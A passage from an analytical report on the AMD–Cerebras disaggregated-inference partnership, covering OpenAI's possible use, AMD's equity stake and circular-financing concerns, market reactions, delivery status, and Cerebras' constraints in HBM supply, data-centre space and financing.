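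OpenAI will have access to both halves of the system and could in theory connect them itself. But Cerebras hosts OpenAI's wafers, and if the Helios racks were in another company's data centre, several gigabytes of KV cache might have to travel between the sites for each answer. Using Helios racks that Cerebras had installed beside the wafers would be simpler.

Brendan Burke, a research director at the technology research firm Futurum Group, thinks OpenAI could benefit most. He said OpenAI had been unable to serve GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at scale, and that the partnership could take its "10 million agent users" off the waitlist for fast inference. In his view, using wafers for prefill wastes the scarcest chips in the system. If the fivefold gain held in production, OpenAI could serve several times as many people with the same wafers.

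In a rough calculation that uses Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for OpenAI's model, whose size is not public, 30,000 wafers could generate about 100,000 answers at once if they did no prefill. Shared among 10 million people, that would give each person about 14 minutes of generation a day, compared with about 3 minutes if the wafers had to spend 80% of their time on prefill.

Agents that resend mostly cached text would gain much less, so Burke's argument is strongest for users who often send long, new documents or whose caches the system has had to delete.

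If OpenAI did use the service, it might keep much of the benefit. It has agreed to buy capacity measured in megawatts, so extra tokens from each megawatt would go to OpenAI first, unless the contract adjusts the price. Cerebras could still gain if the better economics persuaded OpenAI to take up its option on more capacity, but they could also let OpenAI meet its needs with the 750 megawatts it has already ordered.

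All of this is speculation about what OpenAI might do. In their July release, AMD and Cerebras mention OpenAI only in Cerebras' warning to investors, as one of the customers Cerebras depends on. OpenAI made GPT-OSS-120B, the first model Cerebras moved to the split system, but anyone can download and run that model, so its use isn't evidence that OpenAI is a customer of the joint service.

### AMD's stake in Cerebras

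AMD became a Cerebras investor months before the partnership. In February 2026, Cerebras closed a $1 billion funding round, led by Tiger Global, that valued it at about $23 billion, including the new money. Latham & Watkins (2026), AMD's law firm in the deal, lists AMD among the investors, along with Benchmark, Fidelity, Coatue and others.

The law firm doesn't give the size of AMD's investment, but all the investors in the round together bought only about 4.3% of Cerebras, so AMD must have bought less. *Principal Stockholders*, a section of Cerebras' April filing, lists the investors who owned more than 5% of the company. AMD is not among them, so its total holding, including any shares it had bought earlier, was no more than 5%.

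AMD's Cerebras shares had gained at least three-quarters in value in about five months by the day of the AMD announcement, when Cerebras traded above $220. Dividing the $23 billion valuation by the roughly 185 million shares that existed before the public offering gives a purchase price of about $124 per share. AMD probably paid less, because such valuations usually count employees' options too.

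AMD is unlikely to have made the deal to push up the value of its stake. Even if it had bought the entire February round, the rise in Cerebras' share price that day would have earned it only about $100 million on paper, a little over 1% of its data-centre division's quarterly revenue.

### The worry about circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. The sales are real, but the supplier has helped pay for them, so its revenue can make demand look stronger than it is. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the investment.

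TechRadar raises this concern because AMD and Cerebras disclosed no financial terms and AMD has linked investments to sales before. On 22 July, the day before the Cerebras announcement, AMD (2026) committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal for up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs. AMD has also promised shares to OpenAI and Meta if they buy enough chips and its share price reaches certain levels. Shan and colleagues calculate that if AMD's share price reaches $600, these shares could be worth about 105% of what the customers pay. AMD's other shareholders would then, in effect, have paid for the chips.

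| Supplier | Customer | What the customer buys | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Cerebras | Helios racks, number undisclosed | AMD owns a small stake in Cerebras |
| AMD | Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs | AMD to invest up to $5 billion |
| AMD | OpenAI | Helios racks | OpenAI can earn AMD shares |
| Cerebras | OpenAI | 750 megawatts of capacity, for more than $20 billion | OpenAI lent $1 billion and can earn Cerebras shares |

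AMD's deal with Cerebras has the basic elements of circular financing, since AMD owns part of a company that plans to use its racks. But there is no evidence that AMD invested on condition that Cerebras would buy the racks. It is also not known how many racks Cerebras will take, whether it will pay full price, or whether AMD has offered it credit or shares.

The sums involved make the concern less serious here than in the Anthropic deal. Cerebras had $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, about $1 billion of it restricted, and then raised another $6.4 billion in its public offering. A hundred Helios racks would cost about 5% of that total, so Cerebras could buy them without AMD's money. Cerebras also has a clear use for the racks, and AMD's stake evidently didn't stop it from choosing Nvidia and Amazon as prefill partners too.

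A bigger risk is that these companies all depend heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI's contract makes up most of Cerebras' backlog, and OpenAI is also one of AMD's main customers for Helios. If OpenAI had to cut its spending, AMD could lose sales to both OpenAI and Cerebras, and its Cerebras shares could lose value at the same time. The partnership adds a little to this risk, most of which existed before the deal.

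### How investors reacted

Cerebras shares rose nearly 5% on 23 July, to more than $220, according to TechNews, which drew on CNBC's coverage. The rise added over $2 billion to the company's market value, more than twice the revenue it had forecast for 2026. Investors were presumably pricing in years of growth, and some of the rise may have been unrelated to AMD.

The shares were still well below their early peak. They opened at $350 on their first day of trading in May and closed that day at $311.07. According to Webull's *CBRS Stock Alert*, the stock on 23 July was a little over 18% below its high for the year, but $220 is 29% below even the first day's close.

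Investors responded much more strongly to later news. Shares rose 17% in November on the Microsoft deal and growing revenue, and 26% in December on the Nvidia partnership. Nvidia's GPUs are far more widely used than AMD's, which probably explains some of the difference.

The effect on AMD is harder to isolate because the company launched Helios the same day and had announced the Anthropic deal the day before. Either would matter far more to its shareholders than a partnership with no stated value. AMD's shares had already risen 121% in 2026, according to TechRadar, which suggested that Cerebras might need the partnership more than AMD does.

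### What analysts and engineers thought

Burke was the most enthusiastic of the analysts, and many others already viewed Cerebras favourably. Reuters' *Cerebras Gets Street Behind Its Unique Dinner-Plate AI Chips* (2026) reported on 8 June that at least nine brokerages had begun covering it with bullish recommendations, and the shares rose 3% that day to $207.54. But these recommendations came more than six weeks before the AMD announcement, and several were from banks that had managed Cerebras's share offering, including Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. The offering's underwriters had earned at least $130 million in fees.

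Digital Citizen was more cautious. It considered the strategy good for AMD but wanted independent tests against Nvidia's systems, and warned that large GPU racks, wafers and fast networks would need a lot of power and cooling.

Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave the partnership only one sentence, in the introduction to their long review of AMD's event, even though they had become much more optimistic about AMD itself. They had once given AMD no chance of catching Nvidia in AI chips, but now gave it "a great chance of success" if it could fix the shortage of stable GPU clusters for its own software engineers and the slow production of Helios.

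The production problem affects Cerebras because it needs racks that much larger customers are also waiting for. Shan and colleagues report that each rack needs more than 550 extra chips, called retimers, to clean up signals that weaken in the copper cables between the GPUs and switches. The retimers make the racks slower to assemble and more expensive. They also increase electricity use, which reduces the tokens per watt that the partnership is supposed to improve.

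## Has the joint service been delivered, and what could hold it back?

Cerebras delivered a first version on time. Since 14 November 2026, AMD GPUs have processed prompts for one model on Cerebras Cloud while Cerebras' CS-3 systems generate the answers. It is less clear whether Cerebras has received any of the Helios racks it planned to install by the end of the year. A shortage of those racks would probably hurt AMD more than Cerebras, which can use older AMD GPUs or Nvidia's instead. Data-centre space and money look like tighter limits on the service than the supply of racks.

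### What is running

In its second-quarter results on 12 August, Cerebras wrote that it had "stood up" disaggregated inference with AMD, meaning it had a working installation, and that the system would be in production in the fourth quarter. It met that target when it switched over its shared endpoint for GPT-OSS-120B two days after publishing its third-quarter results. Talpade announced on 17 November that the system was "now in production".

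An endpoint is the address where a customer's software sends requests, and a shared endpoint serves many customers from the same machines. Developers who used that endpoint after the switch presumably ran on both companies' hardware without needing to change anything. So customers can use the joint service, at least with this model.

| July plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Service on Cerebras Cloud in the second half of 2026 | In production since 14 November for GPT-OSS-120B |
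| Helios racks in Cerebras' data centres before the end of 2026 | Unclear, because Cerebras has named only "AMD Instinct GPUs" |
| Up to 5x the tokens per second per watt on Kimi K2.6 | 5x the throughput per megawatt reported for GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model |

Talpade doesn't give the number of machines. GPT-OSS-120B fits on two wafers, so the smallest possible installation would draw about 50 kilowatts, plus the GPUs. A busy public endpoint surely needs more than that, but it is still far from the "hundreds of megawatts" that Cerebras plans for its own cloud and its partners by the end of 2027. The switch also took place on a Saturday, when traffic may not be typical.

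A larger model such as Kimi K2.6 would be a harder test, because the system would have to spread every KV cache across at least a dozen wafers.

### Are the GPUs in Helios racks?

"AMD Instinct GPUs" could mean Helios or the older eight-GPU servers. In August, Cerebras' management still linked the fivefold gain to Helios racks, according to 杨. But several details suggest the November service runs on older hardware.

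Timing is one reason to doubt that the working system Cerebras reported on 12 August used AMD's Helios racks. Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026) records that in early August AMD expected to ship the first racks in the third quarter and increase production in the fourth quarter and through 2027, so any rack a customer had by 12 August would have been among the first. GPT-OSS-120B also fits easily on one GPU, so it doesn't need a rack-scale machine, and AMD's transfer software was more mature on the older chips. Both companies would also have had good reason to advertise Helios if the new service had used it.

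This doesn't mean the racks are late, since the July plan gives AMD until 31 December, according to SiliconANGLE. Cerebras may also be testing some that don't yet serve customers.

### Cerebras' place in the queue for Helios

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are all waiting for far more AMD hardware than Cerebras is. If a Helios rack and its cooling draw 250 kilowatts (AMD hasn't published the figure), Anthropic's first gigawatt alone would take about 4,000 racks.

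Cerebras needs very few racks by comparison. The earlier estimate for OpenAI's 750 megawatts of wafers was 170 to 650 racks, depending on the length of the answers. On the same assumptions, 300 megawatts of wafers would need about 70 to 260 racks, which would cost roughly $350 million to $1.4 billion. If AMD delivered Anthropic's first gigawatt over six months, it would be making racks fast enough to fill Cerebras' whole order in less than two weeks.

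A small order is easy for AMD to fit in but also easy to postpone. AMD's financial ties to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic give it strong reasons to keep those customers on schedule, and no public contract sets a delivery date for Cerebras. AMD will probably supply a few racks early, because it wants to show the joint system working, and wait until production improves to supply more.

Production of the Helios rack started slowly because its cabling is difficult, and AMD's third-quarter results don't show how far production has recovered. The $8.5 billion of data-centre revenue doesn't separate out Helios, and even a hundred racks would have added only about $0.5 billion. The increase in production matters a lot to AMD because its August outlook, as Dolphin Research summarizes it, is for data-centre revenue to double and then more than double again by 2027.

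If Helios were delayed, Cerebras could keep using whichever Instinct GPUs it has now. It could also turn to Nvidia, whose GB300 racks are already in full use elsewhere and work with the same CS-3 systems. The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) notes that the two companies didn't disclose the financial terms of their deal, so it is unclear whether Cerebras has promised to buy any of those racks. But with a second supplier, the service could still grow despite a delay at AMD, though AMD would lose the sales.

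### Does Cerebras avoid the shortage of HBM?

The joint service depends on the HBM supply chain because every Helios rack contains 31 terabytes of HBM. Cerebras says it avoids HBM and other scarce components, which is true of the wafers themselves.

By the estimate above, one Helios rack would handle the prompts for about 46 to 176 wafers. That is roughly 180 to 680 GB of HBM per wafer, or 4 to 15 times the wafer's own memory.

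Still, a company selling very fast inference can probably make a limited supply of HBM go much further by using wafers for decode. Under the same assumptions, 19 wafers could serve 64 users of Kimi K2.6 at 750 tokens per second each, with 8 to 30 GPUs processing the prompts. The TileRT program needed eight Nvidia GPUs to give a single user 340 tokens per second. The models may differ, and the wafer figures are estimates, but the gap is wide enough that large errors in those estimates wouldn't close it.

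Cerebras also has a fallback that GPU companies lack. If it can't get enough GPUs, it can process prompts on its wafers too, as it did before November, but with lower throughput. Connecting wafers to GPUs that a partner already owns requires no new HBM.

In November, Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that "long lead times in GPUs" and their higher cost create an opportunity for Cerebras, particularly in hardware sales, Wheatley reports. This argument applies best to customers who buy wafers in place of GPUs. Long lead times also affect customers who want the split system, though less, because they need fewer GPUs.

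Cerebras avoids HBM but still depends on the companies that make it. Each CS-3 comes with a server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, and those companies also make most ordinary memory. A thousand CS-3s would need 6 petabytes, as much as the HBM in nearly 200 Helios racks. Ordinary memory is cheaper and easier to make than HBM, but a general memory shortage would affect Cerebras as well.

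### Data-centre space

A cloud company needs data-centre space before its machines can earn anything. Cerebras called this space the main limit on its growth in June, and has been adding it quickly since. In August it had more than 600 megawatts live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November the figure was 700 megawatts, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Cerebras (2026) announced in July that it would open its first European data centre by the end of 2026 and reach 200 megawatts across France and the Nordic countries by the end of 2027. Cerebras expects part of that capacity to support OpenAI. If builders or power companies are late, wafers and GPUs that Cerebras has already paid for could sit in storage.

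The shortage of space makes the AMD partnership more valuable, because Helios should let Cerebras get more tokens from each megawatt. At 250 kilowatts each, the Helios racks would draw about 5% to 18% of the combined power for Helios and the wafers, which is worthwhile if throughput per megawatt increases severalfold.

Cerebras also has to make enough wafer systems to fill the space. It planned to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, with new production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It says it has secured the silicon wafers it needs from TSMC. More capacity does not guarantee more output, though, and Cerebras is also changing products. The CS-4 was nearing full production in November.

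Cerebras' new system, the CS-4, may help with the factory problem. SemiAnalysis reports that its more modular rack is easier to manufacture and quicker to install, at about the same cost as the previous generation. But Cerebras' AMD service runs on the CS-3, so engineers will have to test the connection again on the CS-4 before the service can use it.

### Paying for the expansion

700 megawatts would power 28,000 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each. Their parts would cost about $12.6 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $450,000 for each system and its server. Cerebras would need to build fewer than that, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power and it has already installed some systems. The cost would still be large for a company that had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, some of it restricted, and could borrow another $850 million.

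The CS-4 should make this cheaper. Each of its wafers draws a little over 40 kilowatts, so 700 megawatts would power only about 16,000 of them. If the cost per wafer stays the same, the parts would total about $7.3 billion.

Using about 40% fewer wafers in the same data centres would also leave Cerebras with about 40% less SRAM for models and KV caches. Each conversation would finish sooner and free its space, but a large model would still need as many wafers as before. SemiAnalysis expects pairing the CS-4 with HBM-based systems to do much to overcome its limited memory. The change to CS-4 therefore gives Cerebras more reason to pair its wafers with GPUs, and makes it harder for the company to present HBM as unnecessary.

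Cerebras is spending ahead of its revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $549 million on property and equipment, about three times as much as a year earlier. The direct cost of its cloud and other services rose fourfold in the second quarter, to $101.4 million, against revenue of $126 million.

Cerebras did better in the third quarter than it had forecast. Its "core" revenue, which excludes certain data-centre costs passed on to customers and the accounting effect of share warrants given to them, rose 70% to $230.9 million. Its adjusted operating loss was 14% of core revenue, compared with the 23% to 25% it had expected. For the fourth quarter it forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, about 39% above the third quarter at the midpoint. The AMD service started halfway through the quarter and on one model, so most of that increase presumably has to come from new capacity.

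Feldman said in November that Cerebras was looking at ways to finance its growth. Selling shares would have been unattractive then, because they had been trading below their May offering price before the results. The share price rose after the Microsoft and Nvidia announcements, which should make selling shares easier.

### Who gets the capacity?

Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of September, up from $25.4 billion three months earlier. It expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026 and plans to triple revenue to around $2.9 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, the existing contracts would take about nine years to complete, so Cerebras has to keep growing quickly after that year. Zhitong Finance reports that management presented 2026 as a year of preparation for this work.

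Cerebras's other customers need the same wafers and data centres as OpenAI, so OpenAI's large share of the backlog doesn't imply a shorter wait for the others, contrary to what Wheatley infers. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts by the end of 2028, more than all the capacity Cerebras has secured by the end of 2027.

New customers will add to the competition for space. Microsoft signed a contract about a month before the November results, and Feldman expected revenue from it to begin in the first quarter of 2027. Oracle expects to offer Cerebras inference on its cloud service in 2027. In the second quarter, Cerebras signed six deals worth more than $30 million each, according to 杨.

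The backlog grew by only $0.7 billion in the third quarter, and Wheatley reports concern that the new cloud deals are small. That total would not yet include Microsoft's contract, which dates from around mid-October, after the quarter ended on 30 September. Oracle's deal may be small, or Oracle may pay by usage, which would add little to the backlog until its customers start sending requests.

Microsoft, a Cerebras customer, also plans to install Helios racks in its own data centres and could in principle connect them to Cerebras systems. Neither the size of its Cerebras deal nor the location of the Cerebras machines is public. If Microsoft only rents capacity in Cerebras' data centres, it will be another large customer using the same 700 megawatts as OpenAI and the developers on Cerebras Cloud.
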